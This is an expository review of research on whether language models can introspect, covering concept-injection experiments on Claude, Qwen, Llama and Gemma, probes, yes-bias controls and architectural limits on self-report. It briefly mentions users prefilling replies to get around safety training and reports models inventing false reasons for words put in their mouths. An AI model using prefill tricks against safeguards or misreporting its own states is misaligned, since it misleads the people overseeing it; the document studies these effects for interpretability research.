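Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, numbered 0 to 61. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mostly altered the model at layer 37, which left it 24 layers (38 to 61) in which to detect the alteration and turn it into a report.

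Layers 0 to 37 never receive the alteration at any position, so even an excellent detector of out-of-place ideas in layer 20 would be useless here. Processing more tokens does not help much either. If layer 50 detects something odd at one token, later tokens can read that result in layer 51 at the earliest, which leaves 11 layers no matter how many tokens follow. The model can pass information back to earlier layers only by printing a word. A printed "yes" enters at layer 0 and passes through all 62 layers, but the only information it carries is the word itself.

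If the answer comes ten positions after the altered token, there are still about 93 million routes between them, one for each way of dividing the ten steps among the 24 layers. This number does not measure how many of those routes the trained network uses.

An alteration at layer 60 would leave only one layer after it. Adding a bread pattern there could easily make the network output the word "bread", but one layer would leave little room for the extra step that Lindsey's yes-or-no question requires. Some of the 24 layers after layer 37 may also be used for something else. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, concepts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report appear from about 38% to 92% of the way through its layers, and the last layers mostly represent the word it is about to output.

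The shortage of layers affects ordinary tasks too. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to work out where a walker on a grid ends up after 100 moves and turns. A transformer that follows the walk step by step must store each updated position at least one layer above the last, so it soon runs out of layers. The transformer they tested reached 68% accuracy. A modified version, in which every layer can read a blend of all layers from every earlier step, reached 100%, but it can no longer train on all positions at once. A standard transformer would also run out of layers if it had to update a running record of its own internal state at each step.

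### Running the weights without reading them

The grid contains activations but not weights, the numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) calls the weights a network's program. A transformer runs this program on every token but has no equivalent of the List command that let the GW-BASIC program print itself. Each layer multiplies activations by weights and passes on the result.

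The result of a model's computation depends on its weights, so the model can pick up something about them from how they affect its processing of the current text. For example, a model that training has made cautious may compute a strong preference for the safer of two options. It could report that preference, but it cannot retrieve the weights that produced it.

A designer can add the missing path. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (2022) describes a network that Jürgen Schmidhuber designed in 1993, in which every weight has an address and the network's outputs can select a weight, read its value and change it. In the newer design by Irie and colleagues, a weight matrix W produces its ordinary output together with two patterns, q and k, and a learning rate β. The network applies W to both patterns and then changes W so that its response to k moves towards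 its response to q. Leaving out some scaling functions, the update is

W ← W + β(Wq − Wk) ⊗ k

where ⊗ builds a matrix from two lists of numbers. The network reads its weights by testing how they respond to patterns it has generated. Irie and colleagues built this for fast learning and tested it on recognising images and playing games. A network that can read its weights in this way would still have to learn to describe them.

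### Networks that carry a fixed state

A recurrent network carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next, partly overwriting it each time, instead of keeping a cache. State-space models such as Mamba do the same, and *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) explains that the size of the state limits how much such models can recall. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the memory a recurrent model needs to recall stored associations exactly grows at least in proportion to their number.

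This matters when a model is asked about its past states. A transformer asked what it was representing 5,000 tokens ago can fetch cached information from that position. A recurrent network has only the information that survived 5,000 updates, and it could not choose what to keep based on the question because it made those updates before the question was asked.

In return, a recurrent layer can keep working on its own earlier result without passing it to a higher layer. Fan and colleagues had networks follow short programs that set, changed and tested variables. With three variables, an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 82.8% and a transformer 33.7%. With five variables, the LSTM fell to 32.1%, because all the values had to fit into one vector. A recurrent network might therefore track a few facts about itself well but recall a particular past state poorly. Newer state-space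 models gain less from recurrence. *A Comparative Analysis* cites a proof that one of them, Mamba, cannot solve state-tracking problems in general, and neither can a transformer.

### Networks that loop

Looped models run the same layers several times for each token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced the Ouro models, the larger of which runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer-steps. Looping lets earlier layers use what later layers computed. What layer 37 computes in one loop enters layer 0 in the next, so the imaginary detector in layer 20 could then examine it.

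Whether the information lasts that long depends on the kind of loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*. "Carry" loops, such as Ouro's, receive the prompt once and afterwards have it only in the looped state, while "re-read" loops receive it again every time. A re-read loop starts from random noise and is trained to reach the same answer from any start. Noise four times the size of the starting state reduced every carry model to broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times its size left the re-read models largely unaffected. This robustness is good for reliability but possibly bad for introspection, since a network that recovers so completely may keep no trace of the disturbance.

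More loops do not automatically bring better reports. Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, found that Ouro models recognise planted concepts mainly when these are planted in the final loop. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to read from Ouro's loops whether an answer would be correct, but notes that its results do not show the model itself using this information.

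### Networks that choose among experts

*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the ten leading models with published designs were all mixture-of-experts models. In such a model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The formula in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows that the chosen experts' outputs enter the residual stream just as an ordinary layer's output does, so the paths through the grid stay the same.

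The routing itself is harder to report. The router scores every expert, including those it does not select (*Routes of Reasoning*, 2026), but only the chosen experts' outputs go into the stream. Ye and colleagues split the stream exactly into a part that can affect the router's scores and a part that cannot. The first part predicted the top expert in the same layer about 99% of the time, but the top expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. The signal behind each choice is therefore short-lived, and to report which experts it had used, a model would probably need a way to record the choices as they happened. The part of the stream that does not affect the router's scores still passes through the experts and onward, so it remains available for a report.

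### Networks that revise a whole draft

*How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) explains that diffusion language models start from noise, which in most open models is a row of blanks, and remove a little of it at every step. The model processes the whole draft at each step instead of writing from left to right, so information can flow from later positions to earlier ones, which never happens in an ordinary transformer.

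Between steps, however, a standard diffusion model keeps less than a transformer does. Jo, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion*, describe a "sampling wall", where the model computes detailed probabilities for each position, draws tokens from them, and passes only the tokens to the next step. Because it has no cache of its earlier computations, anything it reports about an earlier step must come from the draft. Such a report fails Lindsey's requirement that the influence stay internal, so the model can introspect only within a single step.

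Jo and colleagues let the network draw on its previous step by adding each position's final hidden state to its input at the next step. Accuracy on a number puzzle rose from 45% to 56.3%, so the network used the carried state, at least for arithmetic. *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) goes further by training the network to produce a hidden state that will be useful later.

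### Networks with nothing to say it with

A plain image classifier runs a picture through its layers once and gives a score to each of a fixed list of categories, such as "loaf" or "brick". Altering layer 12 may change the top category from "loaf" to "brick", but the output is still a claim about the picture. The classifier has no way to report that layer 12 has been altered, however much information about the alteration its last layer holds.

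An engineer would have to add an output for this and train it on altered and unaltered runs. If the rest of the network stays fixed during that training, the new output is a probe. Whether it gives the system's own report or an outsider's reading then depends on whether one counts it as part of the system. A language model does not need an added output, because its ordinary output can express claims about anything, including itself.

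### What a probe found and the model could not report

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026) measured how much information actually arrives and how much of that the model reports. They used OLMo 3 32B, a 64-layer model whose developers have published copies from every stage of its training.

The model reads nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." While it processes one sentence, the experimenters add the same vector to the residual stream at every token of that sentence, without changing the words. In half the trials the vector stands for a concept, and in the other half it points in a random direction. The prompt explains that sentences may have been altered internally, asks which one was altered, and ends just before the number of the answer. The model's answer is the digit from 1 to 9 that it scores highest, so random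 guessing is correct 11.1% of the time.

The experimenters also record the model's activations in a later layer at the token where it must answer. They use a linear probe, which can only compute sums of activations with fixed weights, to predict which sentence was altered. The table gives results for vectors four times as long as a typical activation and a probe on layer 24.

| Stage of training | Layer altered | Probe correct | Model correct |
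|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

After 8.4 billion tokens, less than 1% of pretraining, probes could read the location almost perfectly at the place where the model formed its answer, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. The comparison slightly favoured the probes, since each had been trained on 288 labelled trials and the model had been given none. A network so early in training may also be unable to follow the question. But by the end of pretraining, without any post-training, the model usually answered correctly.

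Moving the alteration from layer 0 to layer 6 reduced the model's accuracy by more than half. A lack of layers is an unlikely explanation, since 57 remained after the alteration instead of 63. The probe's lower score shows that the signal was somewhat weaker, but most of it was still present. Perhaps an alteration at layer 0, where the stream holds little more than the identity of each word, resembles a garbled word, which a network would likely learn to detect during training. Rubin and colleagues did not test this. They also chose the layer-0 setting because it gave the released model its best score, so 89.6% is close to the ceiling for their test and not a typical figure.

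The signal does not depend on training, because attention spreads a disturbance to later positions even in an untrained network. When the network still had its initial random weights, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The experimenters then removed the instructions and the question, and tried three other random networks with a vector twice as strong. Probes scored 31.5% just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens of unrelated text, compared with about 11% when nothing was altered.

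Another check directly confirms the path analysis. When Rubin and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the altered sentence in every layer after the alteration, the alteration had exactly zero effect at later positions. When they made the alteration in a layer above the one they were recording, the recordings did not change.

The probes trained on the random networks did no better than chance once the experimenters removed the sentence numbers from the text.

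### Survival, arrival and use

These results suggest that an accurate internal report has three requirements, each of which can fail separately.

- **The information survives.** A recurrent network may overwrite it, and a standard diffusion model discards it when it draws tokens.
- **It reaches the place where the answer forms.** With attention to the altered sentence blocked, the disturbance never got to any later position, and an answer has to form at a later position.
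- **Something there has learned to use it.** After 8.4 billion tokens of training, OLMo had the location available at the right token and answered at chance.

When a network answers wrongly, a probe at the answering position can help identify which requirement failed. If the probe finds the information there, the network failed to use it. If the probe finds nothing, the information may have been lost on the way, or it may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

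Even in a fully trained model, much of the information a report could draw on has little influence on it. *Verbalizable Representations* split Claude Sonnet 4.5's activation pattern for a concept into two parts. The first part, built from directions that tend to make the model say particular words, immediately or later, accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance. The second was the remainder. The paper then asked the model to think of a sport, for example, and name it, and swapped in a different sport using one part or the other, at equal strength. The new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials using the first part and 5% using the remainder.

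## Planting a concept in a model and asking whether it notices

When researchers replace a model's internal pattern for one sport with the pattern for another, the model names the new sport. It would do so even if nothing in the network had detected the swap. In 2025, Lindsey published a test meant to distinguish detecting such a change from naming the new concept without detecting it. He planted a concept unrelated to the conversation, then asked the model whether it noticed one and, if so, what it was.

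### How concept injection works

To make a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the activations in one layer, at the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words and averaged the results. The vector is the difference:

v = (activations for "bread") − (average activations for the other words)

Suppose the layer had only three activations, and they were (4, 1, 7) for bread and (4, 3, 2) on average. The vector would be the difference, (0, −2, 5). The first number cancels because it doesn't depend on the word. It may reflect only that a user has asked to hear about something.

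Lindsey then started a new conversation, multiplied the vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and added the result to the residual stream in the same layer. At strength 2, the toy network would receive an extra (0, −4, 10) at each token. The injection began just before the question and continued through the whole reply.

In that conversation, a researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. After a scripted "Ok" from the model, he asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The sham trials use the same words but inject no vector.

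Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, and name the right concept or a closely related one. The claim also had to come no later than the first mention of the concept.

The order matters because an injected bread pattern pushes the model to write about bread. Once it has written "bread", the model can notice that the word doesn't fit and infer tampering, as anyone reading the transcript could. This happened, especially when Lindsey injected concepts in late layers. In one reply the model denied detecting anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then said it had detected an injected thought about amphitheaters. Lindsey counted such replies as failures. If the "yes" comes first, the visible text up to that point is the same as in a sham trial, so any difference in the answer must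 come from the altered activations or from chance in word choice.

One weakness of the scoring rule is that its examples of acceptable replies include the model saying it is "drawn to the idea of" the concept. In that reply, the model makes the claim and names the concept at the same time, as in his example of the model pushed to say "love".

### How often Claude detected an injected thought

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best setting, strength 2 in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials with no planted concept. If its true false-alarm rate were above 3%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 trials would be less than 5%.

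Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of layer and strength and took the 20% from the best combination, which tends to inflate the result. The 20% also counts only trials where the model both detected the concept and named it correctly, so it can't serve as the hit rate in a d′ for detection alone.

The model failed in several ways. At low strengths it usually reported nothing. Sometimes it denied detecting a thought that was plainly influencing it, as when an "ocean" vector led it to add that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths the concept dominated the reply. A model with a strong "vegetables" vector wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it, and stronger injections often produced garbled text.

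A vector could also lead to a "yes" without any detection. It might make "yes" more likely in general, but Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. It might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought about bread would be the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the question to ask the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then bring up bread without claiming a detection, but it still reported detections on 18% of 50 trials.

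The explanation at the start of the conversation made a large difference. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Random vectors had to be much longer before the model reported anything, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors, with every number's sign flipped, worked about as well as the originals at strength 4. Nobody knows what a reversed bread vector represents, and the words the model gave ("mirror", "Pennsylvania") followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspected that the model had made up these words, even if it had detected the injection.

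He also warned against believing the colourful details in successful replies. In one, the model described constellations "appearing vividly in my processing". The experiment supports the claim that the model detected a planted concept and correctly named it as constellations, but it can't test whether the concept appeared vividly.

### Thoughts, text and words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey's second experiment tested whether an injected vector makes the model misread its input, as if the word "bread" had been in the prompt. He injected a concept only while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to say what word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. A judge matched the word to a list of ten, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The repeated sentence had to be exact. All nine Claude models he compared did both tasks well above chance, so the vector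 did not simply overwrite the text. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

Lindsey did not find this very surprising, since researchers already knew that middle layers hold information more abstract than the words in the text. The result was also fragile, as removing the instruction "Answer immediately" made the Opus models much worse at the task. The model also only has to give a word, so it can answer without detecting that the word came from its own internal state.

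The third experiment is closer to ordinary use, where users can write part of a model's reply themselves, sometimes to get around its safety training. Lindsey asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally replied that the word was an accident.

When Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations for the earlier sentence, the model more often accepted "bread" as intended. The transcript had not changed, so the model could not have been relying only on the text to recompute what it would have said. Its answer must have depended on stored activations. Injecting another word's vector had no such effect, and neither did injecting the bread vector after the word "bread" had appeared, so the model was checking the word against something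 computed before it.

The stored activations affected whether the model accepted the word as its own. But when it did, it also invented a false reason for the word, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students did when explaining why they had named Tide.

This effect was strongest in a layer slightly more than halfway through Opus 4.1. The layer that worked best in the first two experiments had no effect here. Lindsey took this as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms for different tasks rather than one general faculty for examining their own states.

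### Holding a concept in mind on request

In his fourth experiment, Lindsey used instructions to get the model to think about a concept, instead of planting it. He asked the model to write out a sentence while thinking about aquariums, for example, or while not thinking about them, and measured how closely its activations aligned with the aquarium vector. They aligned more closely when he told the model to think about aquariums, but even when he told it not to, most models represented aquariums more strongly than words he hadn't mentioned.

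Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as instructing the model to think about them. Mentioning aquariums in a positive or negative sentence had little or no effect, so the model was responding to the request and not just to the tone around the word. The pattern had faded by the last layer, where it could have affected the output, in Opus 4.1 but not in the older Claude 3 models.

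Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a tool that lists the words a model's activations make it more likely to say later. Researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The tool showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though Claude wrote only the sentence.

Lindsey pointed out that this kind of control may not need introspection. A system can follow an instruction to represent aquariums without any information about whether it has succeeded. However, Anthropic's tool showed "damn" and "failure" when Claude had been told to avoid a concept and the concept appeared anyway. That looks as if the network detected its own failure, but text about forbidden thoughts could also bring up the words people usually write in that situation.

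Lindsey's main caveat across all four experiments was that the models usually failed. He had also used only a few prompts, the vectors might carry meanings he did not intend, and the Claude models differed in too many ways for a comparison to show what made some better. More trials at Anthropic would not solve another problem, which is that outsiders cannot alter Claude's activations. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran concept-injection experiments on a wide range of models and called the current results "fairly messy". He found that other factors could explain much of what looks like introspection in models with public weights, and argued that researchers with special access must show that their models are different.

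### A model that said no

In *Latent Introspection*, researchers at Charles University in Prague tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model with public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found more evidence of introspection inside the network than in its answers. They changed Lindsey's procedure in two ways.

First, they injected the concept only while the model processed the opening message and a fixed reply, and stopped injecting it before asking the question. Later tokens could get the concept only from the cache of the earlier ones. The conversation text was the same with and without an injection, and the model generated no text while the vector was active.

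Second, they began the model's reply with "The answer is" and measured the probability it gave to "yes" as the next word, instead of having it write out an answer. This can reveal a shift far too small to show up in a reasonable number of sampled replies.

When asked directly, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Someone reading its replies would have concluded that it detected nothing. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how information travels through a transformer's cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If we treat these probabilities as false-alarm and hit rates, d′ rose from about 0.1 to about 2.1.

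The researchers also used the logit lens to see which answer the network was forming before its final layer. This method takes the residual stream partway up the network and applies the final output step to it, skipping the remaining layers. After the concept was injected in layers 21 to 42, a signal for "yes" appeared at about layer 48 and came close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. So the final layers largely suppressed information that the network had carried most of the way to an answer.

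The other prompts make it doubtful that the model needed to learn how its own cache works. A false description, which said that somebody had fine-tuned the model's weights, worked about as well as the true one. Without any document, a vague question about whether some concept "seems particularly salient" produced an accuracy of 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Adding a page of meaningless Latin filler raised this to 84%, the best result for this model. The document that helped Qwen so much led Llama 3.3 70B to say yes on nearly every sham trial. The accurate text may have made the model more willing to answer "yes" without giving it any new way to detect a planted concept.

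The vague question is also easier to answer without introspection. If "truth" is unusually active in a model, that activity alone could lead the model to call "truth" salient, even if the model represents nothing about its own state.

### Measuring the recovered concept in bits

The Prague researchers next tested whether the model could tell which concept they had planted. They planted one of nine concepts and gave the model a numbered list of all nine, plus a "no injection" option. They shuffled the list between trials. The model had to answer with a digit, so just making the word "love" more likely would not produce the answer. The model had to connect whatever remained of the concept with that concept's number on the list.

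Counting correct answers can mislead here, because a model that always picks the same concept is right every time that concept comes up. The researchers instead used mutual information, which measures in bits how much an answer reveals about the planted concept:

I = H(answer) − H(answer, given the concept)

H measures uncertainty. The first term is large when the answers vary widely overall, and the second is large when they vary even though the planted concept stays the same. The difference is zero for a model that always answers "love", because both terms are zero, and for a model that answers at random, because both terms are equally high. Perfect answers would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, which is the information needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts.

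At layer 62, again using the logit lens and excluding the "no injection" option, the researchers recovered 0.61 bits with the direct question alone, 1.05 bits with the added document, and 1.66 bits with the best prompt. Recovering 1.05 bits is roughly equivalent to narrowing nine candidates to four, and recovering 1.66 bits to narrowing them to three.

These averages hide large differences between concepts. The table shows some of the results behind the figure of 1.05 bits.

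| Concept | Chosen when it was the planted one | Chosen on average across all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" has the highest score, but the network also chose it when many other concepts had been planted. "Love" is better evidence in one respect, because planting it made the network choose "love" about eight times as often as usual. Planting "bread" left no recoverable trace. The network mostly missed "death" with this prompt, but chose it correctly 89% of the time with the most informative prompt.

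### Apples

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reached a different view of what such networks detect. They repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts and two much larger public models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies, and Llama in up to 31.7%. Neither had a false alarm, but there were only 30 sham trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so false-alarm rates of several per cent would be hard to rule out. At many layers, the models said yes about as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection, so the later experiments focused on layers where this did not happen.

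The models were much worse at naming the concept. Correct answers peaked at 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be familiar, concrete and pleasant things, even when the injected concept was none of these.

Qwen has a general bias toward the word "apple", giving it a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. Llama gives it a probability of only about 0.01%, so Llama's "apple" answers must have some other explanation, which Lederman and Mahowald don't have.

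One proposal is that detection is content-agnostic. Something in the network registers that its processing is unusual but passes on no information about what is unusual. The model answers yes and then has to name a concept. It usually gives a default word, but sometimes the injected vector, which is still pushing the model towards its concept, leads it to the right one. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people, in which a real signal is followed by a made-up account of it.

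Three further experiments bear on this:

- **A visible hint.** Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's scripted "Ok" with the injected concept, such as "Bread". This helped both models name the concept more than it helped them detect the injection. On sham trials they still never said yes.
- **Stopping early.** When the injection ended with the question, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but in layers 50 to 90 its replies mentioned the concept much less often.
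- **Timing.** Qwen often committed itself to "yes" at the first word. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took about 15 words when the injection was in layer 20 and about 43 when it was in layer 35.

The timing result is the strongest evidence against a detector that already identifies the concept, because the right word should then not take longer than the wrong one. The hint result is weaker evidence. Mentioning "Bread" makes it an obvious guess regardless of what information the detector provides, so the result shows that naming can improve without much change in detection, but not that detection carries no content.

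The results from stopping early are mixed. In layers 20 to 40, which include the layer with Qwen's highest detection rate, mentions of the concept did not drop significantly, so something about the concept survived there without further pushing. The wrong guesses may also look more random than they were, because the grader had instructions to be extremely lenient about correct answers. A near miss such as "loaf" for "bread" might have counted as correct, which would have removed evidence of a partly informed detector from the wrong guesses.

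### Does detection carry the concept?

The Prague results seem to contradict a content-agnostic account, since a signal that something is odd isn't enough to pick "love" from a shuffled list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the network recognising them. If a pattern for "love" remains in the cache, attention may favour the matching entry when the model reads the list, leading the model to output that entry's number. The model could do this without representing that somebody planted a thought about love.

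The later version of *Latent Introspection* acknowledges that a content-free alarm and a lingering pattern, working separately, could produce both of its main results. It also reports that, across 24 prompts, those that produced more "yes" answers after an injection also tended to let the researchers recover more about the concept (a correlation of 0.68). That would fit a single mechanism. But a prompt can also raise "yes" answers on sham trials, and with the prompt that revealed the most about the concept, the model detected injections no better than chance. Two larger models showed no significant correlation.

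Results with random vectors count against a purely content-agnostic account. If the models detected any disturbance regardless of its direction, random vectors should trigger detection as often as concept vectors of the same length. In the Prague experiments, random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points on average, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1. Opus 4.1 was also much less sensitive to random vectors. So detection, at least in these models, depends on the direction of the disturbance. The models could still detect a disturbance without identifying its direction, as a smoke detector responds to some particles and not others without identifying what is burning.

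The results with the shuffled list are strong evidence that information about a planted concept can reach an answer, or nearly reach it, by an internal route. It is still unclear whether the signal behind the "yes" contains that information, and in the larger public models it probably contains little of it. Comșa and Shanahan's definition would count both kinds of answer as introspection. Neither has been shown to meet Lindsey's fourth criterion, that the model represents the thought as a thought. Singh and colleagues also found that models cannot reliably tell an injection from a manipulation of their input, which suggests that the signal behind the "yes" responds to oddities in general.

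### From planted states to natural ones

With concept injection, researchers know the state before the model reports on it, which is almost never possible with people. If the report changes with the injection, some path leads from the injected layer to the answer.

The path may be of little use for ordinary states. An anomaly detector will respond to the pattern for bread in a conversation about neural networks, but it should not respond to the same pattern in a conversation about sourdough, where the pattern fits. Lindsey considered such a detector one possible explanation of his results. None of his models had been exposed to injections during training, so he reasoned that the detector must have developed for some other purpose, which he did not specify.

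A failure to notice an injected concept is just as hard to interpret. A vector taken from one token of one prompt and added at the same strength to every later token is a crude copy of how a network represents bread when reading about bread. A model that misses four out of five injections might be better or worse at noticing states it produced itself.

Anthropic's sport swaps came closer to testing a natural state, because Claude had chosen the original sport itself, but a model can name a sport without detecting that a thought is present. Lindsey's yes-or-no question does test whether the model detects a thought, but researchers have so far used it mainly with thoughts that did not belong to the conversation.

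## Stricter controls on claims of detection

Lindsey's sham trials cannot reveal whether the injection itself makes the model more likely to say yes. If it did, hits would rise while false alarms stayed at zero, and the results would look just like detection. Lindsey checked for this effect in Claude and found no sign of it, but researchers working with public models have found it, along with other ways a model can pass his test without detecting the injection.

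### A push towards "yes"

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", added a concept vector at that sentence's tokens, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought. They compared the logits for YES and NO, the scores a network gives possible next words before turning them into probabilities. Without an injection, the logit for YES was 3.96 lower than the logit for NO. The strongest injection in layer 0 raised YES by 3.19 relative to NO. Accuracy was 97.3% on a measure that corrected for the model's initial preference for NO.

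The injection had almost the same effect on questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?", where it raised YES by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by only 0.01 on average, so the apparent detection was entirely a general shift towards answering YES.

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online post, describes a similar test on 14 public models from five families. For each model, it subtracts the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question. The average difference was 0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero. Individual models ranged from +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters to −2.83 for one with 32 billion, where the shift was larger on the factual questions.

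The post also explains why counting "yes" answers, as Lindsey did, could miss such a push. Suppose an injection raises the logit for YES by 3.2 on every question. If YES starts 4 below NO, its probability rises from about 2% to 31%, and an experimenter will start seeing yes answers. If YES starts 10 below, as it might for "Is the Earth flat?", its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.1%, and the experimenter will see no change.

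The post attributes the shifts to a general loss of certainty, which moves any strong preference towards an even split. If so, an injection should make models more likely to answer "no" to questions whose answer is obviously "yes". This happened in several models with questions such as "Is the Earth round?", and a simple bias towards "yes" cannot explain it. Other models did not fit the pattern.

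A *Latent Introspection* researcher replied that the post's injections, unlike the Prague ones, continued while the model was answering, which adds noise where the experimenter reads the scores. That is a reasonable objection to the 14-model test, but Hahami and colleagues also injected only at an earlier sentence and still saw the push. The Prague team's shuffled list of concepts is stronger evidence against a general yes-bias, because the model answers with a number. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also concludes that detection in the public models it studied does not reduce to any single linear effect.

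### Asking where instead of whether

Hahami and colleagues then replaced the yes-or-no question with one that a push towards YES could not help the model answer. They gave Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a vector at one of them, and began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought in one of the sentences, leaving it to supply the number. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so always giving the same number would score 10%. Llama's highest score was 88%, with the injection in layer 2.

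In another test, they injected a vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked Llama which injection was stronger. They also swapped the strengths to cancel out any preference for the first or second sentence. Llama was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did worse when the two strengths were closer together.

So a model whose yes-or-no answers showed no detection could still use information about where and how strongly it had been altered, but only when the injection was in an early layer. For injections in layer 11 or later, localisation was no better than guessing.

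Hahami and colleagues traced this limit to the number of layers left after an injection. When they injected at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 (the units that fetch information from earlier tokens) shifted most towards the altered sentence. The answer took longer to form: in a version with five sentences, the network's provisional answer, read with the logit lens, was right 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. The disturbance also shrank as it passed through the network. A late injection therefore leaves too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer, as the path analysis would predict.

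### An obsession in the prompt

A model could locate an injection while registering only that something is odd. In Lindsey's experiment, "somebody altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on the same trials, so correct answers cannot show which one the model is responding to. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding a condition that is unusual but involves no injection. In this condition, the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a topic such as olives, that nothing else matters, and that it must bring the topic into every response.

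At first, the models could report only whether a thought had been injected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, detecting many injections with few false alarms, but they also labelled obsession prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of obsession trials, compared with 10.9% of injection trials and no sham trials.

Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, that somebody had manipulated the prompt. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered with one of the two wordings they tried.

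| What the experimenters did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the obsession prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model named the prompt as the source almost as often as it named an injection, and it missed more than half of the obsession prompts, although their text was visible to it. Still, its answers carried some information about the source, since it said "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after an obsession prompt. With the other wording, it performed near chance.

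The choice of injection layer may have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues used the setting at which each model detected injections most accurately. For Llama 3.1 70B, that meant injecting at layer 2 of 80. A vector added that early passes through almost the whole network, much as the prompt does, so the injection and the prompt may be especially hard to tell apart. Lindsey's best results came from injecting about two-thirds of the way through Claude.

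Defenders of a functional definition can also reply that noticing an anomaly with an internal cause is enough. Lindsey's criteria don't require the model to know who or what produced the state it reports. Someone who notices a sudden urge to talk about olives has noticed something about their own mind, whether the urge came from an advertisement or an electrode. In the two-answer version, an obsession prompt also does put a thought into the model, so neither answer describes the situation well.

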